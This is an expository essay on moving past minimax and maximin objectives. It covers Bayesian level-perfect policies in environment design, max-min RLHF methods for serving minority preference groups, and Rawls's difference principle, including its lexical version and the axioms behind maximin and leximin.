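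### The refined game

Their remedy repeats the minimax problem on fewer and fewer levels:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary selects against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those levels.
3. Remove those levels from the adversary's options. Minimise the largest regret on the remaining levels, changing the policy only in other sequences. This is the *refined game*.
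4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping all earlier restrictions, until the adversary has selected every level.

The final policy is *Bayesian level-perfect*. In the maze example, the first round determines how the agent behaves in T-mazes, and in later rounds it learns to solve ordinary mazes, which it can tell apart from T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues prove that after every round the policy is still minimax regret, its regret on the levels already removed is unchanged, and its maximum regret on the remaining levels is no higher. The new policy behaves exactly as before on the removed levels, and its maximum regret on the others cannot rise because the previous policy is always an option in the refined game.

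Behaviour stays fixed because minimising regret again partway through a task can destroy the original guarantee. Suppose an agent sees a signal that is correct 99% of the time, then must bet 100 on whether it is in level A or level B. Following the signal earns 98 on average, a regret of 2 in either level. But both levels are still possible after the signal, so an agent that minimises its largest regret from that point would ignore the signal and toss a coin, raising its regret over the whole task to 100.

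However, fixing behaviour is stricter than necessary and can leave a dominated policy in place. Suppose three levels look identical and the agent takes one action, with these regrets:

| Action | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The lowest possible maximum regret is 1, because every action has an average regret of at least 1 over levels 1 and 2. The first round may therefore select action a, with the adversary choosing levels 1 and 2 equally often. Level 3 looks the same as levels 1 and 2, so the refined game cannot change the action there, and the procedure ends with a even though b dominates it.

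Leximin on regrets would reject a. Beukman and colleagues suggest full leximin for future work, because their method improves only levels that the agent can distinguish from those already settled. They also suggest training on new levels while requiring that performance on earlier levels does not fall. In this example, that requirement would allow the switch to b.

### Experiments with stalled training

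To test the idea, Beukman and colleagues built an algorithm called ReMiDi and compared it with robust prioritised level replay (PLR), which keeps a collection of high-regret levels to train on. ReMiDi starts a new collection after a fixed number of training steps and leaves out levels that look the same as earlier ones. It uses one neural network throughout and updates it only on the parts of a level that differ from earlier levels, so it only approximates the theoretical procedure.

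The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which one, and the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In the rest, the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Random guessing has an average regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret cannot exceed 2 when it is visible. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. On those levels, PLR and ReMiDi both succeeded about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, while PLR's choices were effectively random.

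PLR had therefore reached a minimax regret policy that ReMiDi's policy dominated. More training on the same objective would not have helped, because the objective was already at its minimum.

In the maze experiments, ReMiDi solved more of the test mazes than PLR, which trained almost exclusively on T-mazes. ReMiDi also did better when the adversary could blindfold the agent instead, although PLR still learned to solve many mazes.

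In a fourth experiment, simulated robots learned to walk despite disturbances to their movements. Other levels asked the robot to guess a hidden action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the average walking scores without disturbances over ten runs:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that minimises reward | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
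| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to contain irreducible regret. They report that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy could do well on every level or because the methods measured regret imprecisely. ReMiDi also requires information about which observations each level can produce, and this may be impractical to obtain outside a simulation.

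### Language models for the least satisfied users

Developers often tune language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. With a single reward model for everyone, the preferences of the largest group tend to prevail.

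MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of E[r(u)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r(u)] is the average predicted reward for group u. The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model, π₀, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

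For any positive β, the penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the probabilities of the answers, so only one policy is optimal, and a second pass over the same penalised rewards would change nothing. Where policies would otherwise tie, the penalty favours the one closest to the original model, even if another is better for the other groups.

Suppose group 1 always has the lowest reward and is indifferent between two answers to some question. Group 2 gets a reward of 1 from the first answer and 0 from the second, and the original model gives each answer half the time. MaxMin-RLHF keeps this even split, because any shift would increase the penalty for departing from the original model without helping group 1. A model trained for group 2 alone with β = 0.1 would give the first answer more than 99.99% of the time. If only the users' rewards count as outcomes, the MaxMin-RLHF optimum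 is dominated, because giving the first answer more often would help group 2 without hurting group 1. It is Pareto-optimal only if staying close to the original model also counts as a benefit to each group.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MPO* the related problem that a reward that is always lower than the rest can determine the result almost alone. They adjust the rewards so that no reward is lower than another on every answer. This puts the rewards on a common scale, but a reward that is not the lowest at the optimum can still have no influence.

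Wang and colleagues mainly aim to reduce computation, because MaxMin-RLHF requires several reward models and an unstable round of reinforcement learning. MPO starts with models already tuned for one objective each, raises each model's answer probabilities to a power λₖ, and multiplies the results together, with the powers adding up to 1. They prove that suitable powers give the exact optimum of the max-min objective for the adjusted rewards, so finding those powers replaces reinforcement learning.

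They tested MPO on a model with 7 billion parameters and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With β = 0.1, the power for the humour model fell to about zero. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the original, with other AI models as judges and ties left out:

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
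| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |

Reward Soups, which combines the three single-objective models with equal weights, beats MaxMin-RLHF on all three measures. Wang and colleagues do not comment on this. A tie in the objective does not explain it, because any solution that dominates a bottleneck optimum has the same minimum as that optimum, and the minimum for Reward Soups is 0.2 percentage points higher than for MaxMin-RLHF.

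That gap could be chance, but the original model provides stronger evidence. It would score 50% on every measure against itself, so its minimum is higher than that of all three tuned models. So none of the tuned models was a bottleneck optimum by this measure. Either training had not reached the optimum, or the rewards did not match what the judges preferred.

In the lever game, training had reached the best possible worst case, and only a further pass could improve the other levels. In this comparison, the first pass had not reached it, so a second would have preserved a minimum that was too low. Better optimisation or more accurate rewards would have to come first. With β = 0.5, MPO's lowest score was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF, and neither method dominated the other.

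### Small groups and inaccurate rewards

Rewards are hardest to estimate for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority group poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data. Their method learns features shared by all the groups' preferences, then combines them differently for each group. It learns the shared features from the whole dataset, so a small group's reward estimate no longer depends only on that group's few comparisons.

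They tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the first task the majority preferred short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the second the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority detailed explanations. The minority's average scores were:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
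|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the true rewards would have given the minority 0.808 on reviews, well above the better method's score. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. SharedRep-RLHF improves the estimates that go into the first pass but keeps the same single-pass objective. These scores cover only the minority, so they cannot show whether the majority could have gained without making the minority worse off.

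### Taking the other groups into account

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, treat the max-min objective as the limit of a family of scores,

(w₁r₁ᵖ + … + wₘrₘᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where the r's are rewards and the w's are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, maximising this score is equivalent to the α-fairness used in networks, with p = 1 − α, so the smallest reward counts for more as p falls. For any finite p, the optimum is Pareto-optimal if the rewards and weights are positive. With equal weights and p = −10, for example, (1, 1, 1) scores 1 and (1, 5, 5) scores about 1.12.

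Like adding a small multiple of the sum, this needs no second pass but may lower the minimum slightly. Changing p previously meant retraining the model. Xiong and Singh also reduce the computation this takes by breaking the problem into a series of weighted-average problems and solving each by combining models already tuned for single objectives.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes Pareto improvement an explicit goal for reward models that adapt to individual users. The new model's results across groups must dominate those of a baseline. The method trains a specialised reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialised models' outputs. The final model does not need a user's group as an input.

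They measured how often each model correctly predicted which of two answers a user would prefer:

| Dataset | Users | Standard model | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | Minority | 56.67% | 75.00% |
| Personal-LLM | Majority | 87.88% | 91.06% |
| DSP | Minority | 31.47% | 74.47% |
| DSP | Majority | 78.76% | 78.72% |

Both groups gained on Personal-LLM. On DSP the majority lost 0.04 percentage points, which is negligible but means the result is not strictly a Pareto improvement over the standard model. PAFO did improve both figures over P-RLHF, the personalised method it builds on.

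These comparisons test whether PAFO improves on existing models, not whether another model could dominate PAFO. The DSP figures also average the three minority types together and the two majority types together, so a type could have lost accuracy even though its group's average rose.

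## Rawls's difference principle and its lexical version

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed judging whole societies by a standard much like the bottleneck objective. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), he calls it the *difference principle*. It requires social and economic inequalities to bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged.

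Rawls uses the difference principle to choose only among arrangements that already meet two conditions. A just society must first give everyone the same basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote. It must then ensure *fair equality of opportunity*, so that equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. The difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, such as its tax system and property law, so each entry of the outcome vector is the income, wealth and authority that a typical member of a social group can expect over a lifetime. Rawls defends his principles by asking what people would agree to in the *original position*, an imagined meeting at which nobody knows their own talents or place in society.

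Suppose a society has two groups and five possible tax systems:

| Tax system | Less advantaged | More advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 10 | 10 |
| High taxes | 14 | 20 |
| Moderate taxes | 16 | 30 |
| Low taxes | 12 | 50 |
| Very low taxes | 8 | 52 |

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains why the less advantaged group's income might rise and then fall as taxes are cut. If taxes equalise all incomes, people have little reason to train or to work productively. Lower taxes raise output, which at first leaves more to redistribute, but further cuts leave less.

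The difference principle selects moderate taxes. Rawls claims that it is compatible with efficiency, his word for Pareto-optimality, because once the principle is fully satisfied, nobody can gain unless the least advantaged lose. That is true in the table, where every alternative to moderate taxes gives the less advantaged less than 16. He does not claim that every change the principle requires is a Pareto improvement. The more advantaged lose 22 in the move from very low to moderate taxes, and Rawls accepts such losses because he ranks justice above efficiency.

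But his argument fails if a sixth tax system would give (16, 35). Moderate taxes would still give the less advantaged as much as possible, but the new system would dominate moderate taxes.

### Chain connection and close-knitness

Rawls introduced two assumptions about how the fortunes of different groups are related. *Chain connection* means that whenever a gain for the most advantaged also raises the expectations of the least advantaged, it raises those of every group in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs benefit unskilled workers, they also benefit the semi-skilled. *Close-knitness* means that if any group's expectations change, every other group's change too. Mandle (2014) points out in *Chain connection* that the groups need not gain or lose together.

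Chain connection is meant to ensure that policies for the poorest do not neglect the middle. Close-knitness is meant to rule out ties, since the better-off cannot gain while the least advantaged stay where they are. Rawls thought chain connection likely in a just society because its institutions serve interests everyone shares and its positions are open to all.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that chain connection seemed clearly false. His example was a government that cuts both welfare payments and the top rates of income tax. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, reply that this is not a counterexample, because chain connection covers only changes that benefit the least advantaged.

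They also prove that, under chain connection, the difference principle selects the Pareto-optimal distribution with the smallest gap between the most and the least advantaged. Without chain connection, it can select one with a larger gap. Suppose the only possible distributions among three groups are (3, 4, 12) and (2, 8, 10), with the least advantaged listed first. Both are Pareto-optimal. The difference principle selects (3, 4, 12), which has a gap of 9, while (2, 8, 10) has a gap of 8.

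### The lexical difference principle

Rawls concedes that close-knitness may fail. For such cases he states the *lexical difference principle*, which applies leximin to social groups, from the worst-off to the best-off. It selects (16, 35) over (16, 30). Rawls credits the principle to the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed it in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

Rawls nevertheless kept the simpler version because he expected the lexical one would never be needed. He argued that if the better-off could gain significantly, there would surely be some way to improve the position of the least advantaged as well. In the example, a government that could achieve (16, 35) could probably tax some of the extra 5 and reach something like (17, 33).

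But Rawls cannot assume that surplus can always be transferred to the worse-off, because perfect equality would then be the only optimum. His case for inequality depends on some transfers failing to help the least advantaged. At (16, 30), for example, the more advantaged have 14 more than the others, but higher taxes would not help anyone. He needs the narrower assumption that when a gain to others leaves the least advantaged unaffected, part of it can be redirected to them. This assumption is more plausible here than in most of the earlier settings, because income is easier to redirect than a seat on a panel or spare capacity on a distant network link.

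### Chung's counterexample

The political theorist Hun Chung argued in 2022 that the difference principle can select a dominated outcome even in a society with both of Rawls's properties. Hun Chung, in the Journal of Politics' *Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?*, summarises the argument with graphs. The figures below describe a society like his, with expectations changing steadily from each stage to the next as the most advantaged gain:

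| Stage | Least advantaged | Middle group | Most advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Dip | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| j | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Chain connection holds, because the middle group gains in both stretches where the least advantaged gain. Close-knitness also holds, because nobody's expectations stay level in any stretch. The least advantaged can get at most 5, which they get at both h and j, so the difference principle permits either. But j dominates h, because the middle group gets 3 more at j and the most advantaged get 6 more.

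In a related example, the least advantaged are strictly better off at j than at h, so the difference principle selects j alone. But a society moving along the curve would have to pass through the dip, where the least advantaged become worse off. Chung concludes that the two properties guarantee neither a Pareto-optimal result nor a Pareto improvement at every step.

The first conclusion depends on how we define close-knitness. Chung follows Rawls's description of his graphs, in which the curves have no flat stretches. Rawls also defines close-knitness to mean that one group's expectations cannot change without changing everyone else's. A direct switch from h to j violates that definition, because it leaves the least advantaged at 5. A defender of Rawls can therefore say that Chung's society is not close-knit. However, this reply makes Rawls's efficiency claim true only by assuming that such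 ties never occur, and a curve without flat stretches gives no reason to believe that.

The second conclusion is less damaging. Rawls claimed that every movement towards the best arrangement benefits everyone, but he limited this claim to the range where gains for the best-off also help the worst-off, and the dip lies outside that range. A government could also switch from one tax system to another without passing through those in between.

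The lexical difference principle would select j over h, but Chung has three objections to this repair. It still does not guarantee a Pareto improvement at each step. It is not continuous, so it may treat almost identical cases differently. It also defeats one of Rawls's main purposes in introducing the two properties.

A rule for ranking final outcomes is not designed to provide what the first objection requires. On the third, Rawls says he assumed close-knitness to simplify the statement of the principle, and Mandle notes that Rawls's defence of it does not depend on either property. If ties are possible, Rawls loses the simpler statement but keeps his reasons for giving priority to the least advantaged. The objection about continuity is more serious, because it remains even if exact ties never occur. If the least advantaged got 5.001 at h and 5 at j, both versions would select h, even though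 the middle group would get 3 less than at j and the most advantaged 6 less.

### Gains that leave the worse-off where they were

Suppose a society with two groups can move from (2, 3) to (2, 5). Maximin ranks the two distributions equally, while leximin requires the move. Boyer (2024), in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, argues that the difference principle forbids the move.

Boyer reads the principle as first maximising the position of the worse-off and then breaking ties by minimising inequality. He argues that a society is a cooperative venture, so everyone who contributes should share in any improvement. If the better-off move from 3 to 5 with the help of workers who remain at 2, those workers have, in his view, been exploited.

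Rawls's text supports all three readings of how the principle treats a gain for the better-off that leaves the worst-off unchanged. In his graphs, a gain for one group is no improvement unless the other gains too, which implies indifference. The lexical version requires the gain. But Rawls also says that the higher expectations of the better-off are just only if they belong to a scheme that improves the expectations of the least advantaged, which rules it out. Boyer adds a note from *Justice as Fairness* (2001) in which Rawls compares economic systems whose best results for the less advantaged are equal, and prefers the one that gives the more advantaged less. Pomona College's teaching page *Rawls's Difference Principle* (2021) agrees with Boyer and accepts that the principle then departs from efficiency.

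Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, explains the ambiguity by asking whether the principle requires an inequality or merely permits it. This gives five possible positions, and he finds traces of all of them in Rawls:

| Inequalities that help the worst-off | Inequalities that neither help nor harm them | Matching criterion with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Required | Leximin |
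| Required | Permitted | Maximin alone |
| Required | Forbidden | Boyer's reading |
| Permitted | Permitted | none of the three |
| Permitted | Forbidden | none of the three |

Cohen himself, a socialist critic of Rawls, adopts a version that permits harmless inequalities.

Boyer's reading is consistent with many of Rawls's sentences but fits poorly with Rawls's method. Boyer concedes that people in the original position would immediately accept Sen's reasoning. Someone who might turn out to be in either group loses nothing from the move if they are in the worse-off group and gains 2 if they are in the better-off group. If the difference principle is whatever such people would choose, this reasoning favours leximin.

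The charge of exploitation also depends on the starting point. If strict equality would give (1, 1), the worse-off have doubled their income at (2, 5). They gain nothing only if (2, 5) is compared with (2, 3). Otsuka makes a similar criticism of an argument in *Justice as Fairness*, where Rawls imagines society moving along the curve from equality and stopping at the first efficient point. Otsuka argues that the points are alternative tax systems, so we need not compare each one with the point just before it. Boyer could reply that the worse-off deserve a share of every gain they help to produce, but that is a further moral claim, which does not follow from taking equality as the starting point.

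With three groups, Boyer's requirement that everyone benefit can conflict with the idea of minimising inequality. Suppose a society can move from (2, 3, 9) to (2, 6, 9). The poorest gain nothing, so the requirement forbids the move. But the move lowers both the variance and the Gini coefficient, either of which Boyer suggests using to measure inequality among several groups, so minimising inequality favours it. Refusing the move would leave the second-poorest worse off than they could be, without affecting the rich.

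Otsuka also points out that the worse-off may be different people under different arrangements. If Ann has 2 and Ben has 3 under one tax system, while Ann has 5 and Ben has 2 under another, the sorted vectors are again (2, 3) and (2, 5). Leximin prefers the second system, but Ben has 1 less under it. The gain is harmless only if the same people are worse off in both cases.

### Would such cases arise?

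In *Unjust inequalities. Is maximin the answer?*, Van Parijs applies the three readings to a choice between (1, 1) and (1, 2), and argues that their disagreement depends on an unrealistically short list of options. If both are possible, then something like (1.1, 1.9), or at least (1.1, 1.2), should be possible too. All three readings prefer either of these to both original options.

He applies the same reasoning to an antitrust policy that takes profits from the owners of large companies and gives them to highly paid employees. At first this only redistributes income within the richest 5%, so the readings differ on it. But governments may find it easier to tax salaries than monopoly profits, or enforcement may require thousands of skilled public servants and leave less capacity for redistribution. Once such effects are included, the policy is likely to help or harm the worst-off, so the readings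 agree again.

This is a good reason to expect few exact ties in a national income distribution, but a weaker one where money cannot raise the lowest outcome, as with a patient whom no treatment can help. Rawls largely excludes such cases by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he applies the principle only to people who take part in social cooperation and whose needs and capacities fall within the normal range, and leaves care for serious disabilities to other principles. Critics including Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object to measuring disadvantage by income and wealth because doing so ignores those special needs.

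Cohen has a different reason to doubt that better-off people's gains leave the worst-off unaffected. He distinguishes *strict* and *lax* readings of the difference principle, which differ over which inequalities count as necessary. The lax reading accepts an inequality that is necessary only because talented people would otherwise choose to work less. The strict reading accepts an inequality only if it would be necessary whatever people chose to do. Both readings therefore concern what is feasible, not whether harmless inequalities are allowed.

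Cohen describes a doctor who could earn £40,000 in a hospital post. A salary of £15,000 would cover what the doctor needs to do the job and any special burdens it involves. If the doctor refuses to work for less than £40,000, the lax reading treats the higher salary as necessary. The strict reading does not, because the doctor could accept £15,000 and leave £25,000 for people who are worse off.

On the strict reading, a society at (2, 5) could often move to, say, (3, 4) if the better-off were willing to do the same work for less pay. Cohen conjectures that inequalities appear harmless or beneficial to the poorest only when we take unequal structures and attitudes for granted. If he is right, most of the surplus held by the better-off could go to the worst-off, and the difference principle would require something close to equality.

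### Levelling down

Refusing to move from (2, 3) to (2, 5) leaves the better-off with 2 less and benefits nobody. Critics of egalitarianism call this *levelling down*, and object that equality has no value when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The objection is strongest against someone who values only equality and would choose (1, 1) over (2, 5). Boyer's version never does that, because it maximises the minimum first and so accepts any change that benefits everyone. But it would still choose (2, 3) over (2, 1000).

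Some egalitarians accept the objection. Cohen describes socialists whose real complaint is that some people are badly off while others are very well off, and who have no strong views about inequality between millionaires and billionaires. Levelling down that did not help the badly off would serve none of their purposes, so Cohen concludes that they should permit inequalities that neither help nor harm the worst-off.

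Boyer denies that his version is based on envy. He objects to how the gain arises, and thinks society should use the surplus to find an arrangement that is better for the worse-off. This reply is strong when such an arrangement exists, but leximin would then choose that arrangement too. When none exists, refusing the gain doesn't help the people Boyer wants to protect.

Another reply is that large gaps harm the worse-off in ways that income does not measure. Van Parijs notes that some inequalities can damage an economy by causing mistrust, anxiety, ill health or conflict. Rawls limits the gains of the most advantaged where they would have unjust effects on politics. If the gap at (2, 5) makes the worse-off sicker or politically weaker, their true outcome may be closer to 1.9, in which case leximin also rejects the move. This is often the best reason to resist such gains in practice, but it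 depends on evidence of harm and does not justify refusing a harmless gain.

Finally, an egalitarian can separate what is just from what a society should do. In Cohen's later work, satisfying the difference principle is not enough for full justice. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (2009) explains this with two societies that both satisfy the principle. Talented people in the first cannot do their best work without extra pay, while those in the second can, so incomes there are more equal. Cohen argues that the first society is not fully just, even though its inequality is unavoidable.

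Another post in the same series, Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), reports that Cohen accepted a description of the difference principle as a compromise with injustice. On this view, (2, 5) can be less just than (2, 3) and still be the right choice. This answers the charge that egalitarians must recommend pointless losses, but it gives up Boyer's conclusion that society should refuse the move.

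### Who counts as least advantaged

So far the least advantaged have been a single entry in the outcome vector. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls meant a larger group and would count its total or average benefit. He suggested defining the group as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less than the average unskilled worker. On this reading, gains for some members of the group can outweigh losses for others, but no gain for people outside it can outweigh a loss to the group.

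The answer to the dispute over (2, 3) and (2, 5) can depend on how the group is defined. If the group contains only people below the mean, it excludes the better-off, so its benefit stays at 2 and the dispute returns. If it contains everyone within 5 units of the worst-off, it includes the better-off, so its total rises from 5 to 7 and the principle requires the move to (2, 5).

Simply adding up the group's incomes would cause a new problem. Suppose two people have 10 and 18, and the cutoff for being least advantaged is 20. If the second person's income rises to 25, they leave the group and its total falls from 28 to 10, although nobody is worse off. Tungodden and Vallentyne avoid this by counting everyone's benefits up to the cutoff, which makes the total rise from 28 to 30. They break ties by comparing totals without the cutoff. With a fixed cutoff of 10, their rule ranks (1, 10, 10) above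 (2, 9, 9), because the totals are 21 and 20. Maximin and leximin both choose (2, 9, 9).

However, the least advantaged are usually defined relative to other people, and many relative definitions lead back to something close to leximin. Tungodden and Vallentyne assume only that one option is more just than another if nobody in either option's least advantaged group loses and at least one of them gains. Suppose the group is everyone below the mean:

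| Option | Outcomes | Mean | In the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 9, 20) | 10 | first and second person |
| Q | (1.2, 30, 30) | 20.4 | first person |
| R | (1.5, 1.9, 1.9) | about 1.8 | first person |
| S | (2, 3, 22) | 9 | first and second person |

Q is more just than P, because both members of P's group gain. R is more just than Q, because the first person is the only member of the group in both Q and R, and gains 0.3. S is more just than R, because everyone gains. Calling P more just than S would therefore make the ranking circular, even though the group's total is 10 in P and only 5 in S.

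The step from Q to R shows why. The other two people fall from 30 to 1.9, but neither belongs to the group, so their losses do not count. Once a single person can make up the whole group, even the smallest gain to that person outweighs any loss to the others. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that the same happens with many other cutoffs, including half the median, provided the worst-off person in each option falls below the cutoff. In such cases, an option with a lower minimum can never be more just than one with a higher minimum.

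Setting the cutoff a fixed distance above the worst-off person avoids this result. If the distance is 5, the cutoff is 6 for (1, 5, 10) and 7 for (2, 2, 10). Counting benefits only up to the cutoff gives (1, 5, 10) a total of 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 and (2, 2, 10) a total of 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. The rule therefore prefers (1, 5, 10), accepting a loss of 1 for the worst-off person in exchange for a gain of 3 for the next. It also ranks any dominating option above the one it dominates, so it requires the move from (2, 3) to (2, 5) whatever the distance.

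A weakness of this version is that it uses different cutoffs for the two options it compares. In the last example, it counts the third person's benefits up to 6 in one option and up to 7 in the other, although that person has 10 in both. Tungodden and Vallentyne find it more natural to use one cutoff per comparison, based on the lower of the two minimums. But with a distance of 2, this can produce a cycle. It ranks (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4), and (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) above (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), but (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) above (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3). They leave open whether any rule with shared cutoffs can avoid such cycles, respect Pareto-optimality and still differ significantly from leximin.

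## Arguments for and against absolute priority to the worst-off

Maximin and leximin both give the worst-off person *absolute priority*: no gain to others, however large, can justify lowering the smallest outcome. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin compares such rules using the example of five people and a lifeboat that cannot hold them all. The boat can take either person 1 and one of persons 2, 3 and 4, or person 5 and two of those three, so there are six possible crews.

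Each person gets 10 in the boat and 1 in the water. Every crew leaves someone in the water, so the smallest outcome is always 1 and maximin ranks all six crews equally. Leximin selects a crew of three, because (1, 1, 10, 10, 10) has a larger third entry than (1, 1, 1, 10, 10), and the first two entries are equal.

None of these crews dominates another, because in any pair, each includes someone the other leaves out. Suppose we add the crew {2, 3}. The crew {2, 3, 5} saves the same two people and person 5 as well, so it dominates {2, 3}. Maximin still ranks the two equally, so a planner who used it could leave person 5 in the water for no reason.

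Leximin can save fewer people when doing so helps the worst-off person. Suppose person 1 cannot swim and gets 0 in the water, while the others still get 1 there. Every crew of three then has a smallest outcome of 0, so both rules save person 1 and one other person instead of three others.

Moulin's example of a waste dump shows how little guidance maximin can give. If people live along the whole length of a street and the dump must go somewhere on it, the distance to the nearest resident is zero at every site, so maximin ranks all the sites equally. Leximin puts the dump where the fewest people live nearby.

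### What each rule gives up

*Strong Pareto* requires a rule to rank one outcome above another whenever the first is better for someone and worse for nobody. Maximin violates this because it ranks {2, 3} and {2, 3, 5} equally. It satisfies only *weak Pareto*, which applies when everybody gains.

Maximin also violates independence of unconcerned people, the axiom that someone who gets the same under two options should not affect the choice between them. Suppose two people can have (3, 9) or (4, 4). If a third person has 1 either way, maximin ranks the options equally. If the third person has 10, maximin selects (4, 4). Leximin selects (4, 4) in both cases. As Moulin notes, a planner without this axiom has to settle whose outcomes count before making even a small decision. A town dividing money between two schools could reach a different decision depending on whether it counted a hospital patient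 who is unaffected either way.

Leximin violates *continuity*. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) defines continuity to mean that if every outcome in a sequence is at least as good as a given alternative, then so is the limit of the sequence. Leximin ranks (1 + 1/k, 2) above (1, 5) for every positive whole number k, because the smallest entry of the first vector is higher. As k grows, the first vector approaches (1, 2), which leximin ranks below (1, 5). Maximin satisfies continuity. In this example, it ranks (1, 2) and (1, 5) equally, so the limit is still at least as good as (1, 5).

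The same example shows that no rule can satisfy Hammond equity, continuity and strong Pareto together. *Hammond equity*, named after the economist Peter Hammond, applies when a change affects only two people. If the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses and their order stays the same, the result must be at least as good as before, whatever the size of the gain and the loss. So (1 + 1/k, 2) must be at least as good as (1, 5) for every k above 1. By continuity, (1, 2) must then be at least as good as (1, 5), but strong Pareto ranks (1, 5) higher. Maximin violates strong Pareto, leximin violates continuity, and the sum of outcomes violates Hammond equity.

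| Requirement | Maximin | Leximin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of unconcerned people | no | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | no | yes |
| Hammond equity | yes | yes | no |
| Uses only who has more, not how much more | yes | yes | no |

### Deriving the two rules from axioms

Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, Hammond equity and anonymity, the condition that it does not matter who gets which outcome. Bosmans and Ooghe proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto, continuity, Hammond equity and anonymity.

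Both results depend mainly on Hammond equity, which covers conflicts between two people but can be applied repeatedly to cover everyone. Suppose three people start at (1, 100, 100). Raising the first person to 1.1 while the second falls to 3 gives (1.1, 3, 100), which must be at least as good as the starting point. Raising the first person to 1.2 while the third falls to 3 gives (1.2, 3, 3), which must be at least as good as (1.1, 3, 100). Together, the two steps justify a loss of 97 for each of two people by a gain of 0.2 for one. With more people, the argument takes more steps, each with a smaller gain for the worst-off person.

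*Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) considers rules that handle every possible pattern of welfare and rank any two options only by how people fare under those two. It shows that if such a rule follows leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent, it must always follow leximin. Anyone who accepts leximin for disputes between two people therefore has to reject one of these assumptions about the rule to avoid leximin in larger groups.

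d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give two characterisations of leximin. Both assume strong Pareto, anonymity and the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's outcomes under those two. The first adds a strict version of Hammond equity. The second replaces it with three other assumptions:

- People who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking.
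- Only comparisons of levels count. A planner can know that Ann is better off than Ben, but not whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss.
- The rule is not the reverse of leximin, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person.

The second assumption explains why the priority becomes absolute. Suppose a planner prefers (2, 3) to (1, 5). If only the order of the numbers matters, we can replace 1, 2, 3 and 5 with 1, 1.001, 2 and 1,000. The planner must then also prefer (1.001, 2) to (1, 1,000). A rule that does not depend on the sizes of gains must therefore always favour the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favour the better-off one. The third assumption rules out always favouring the better-off.

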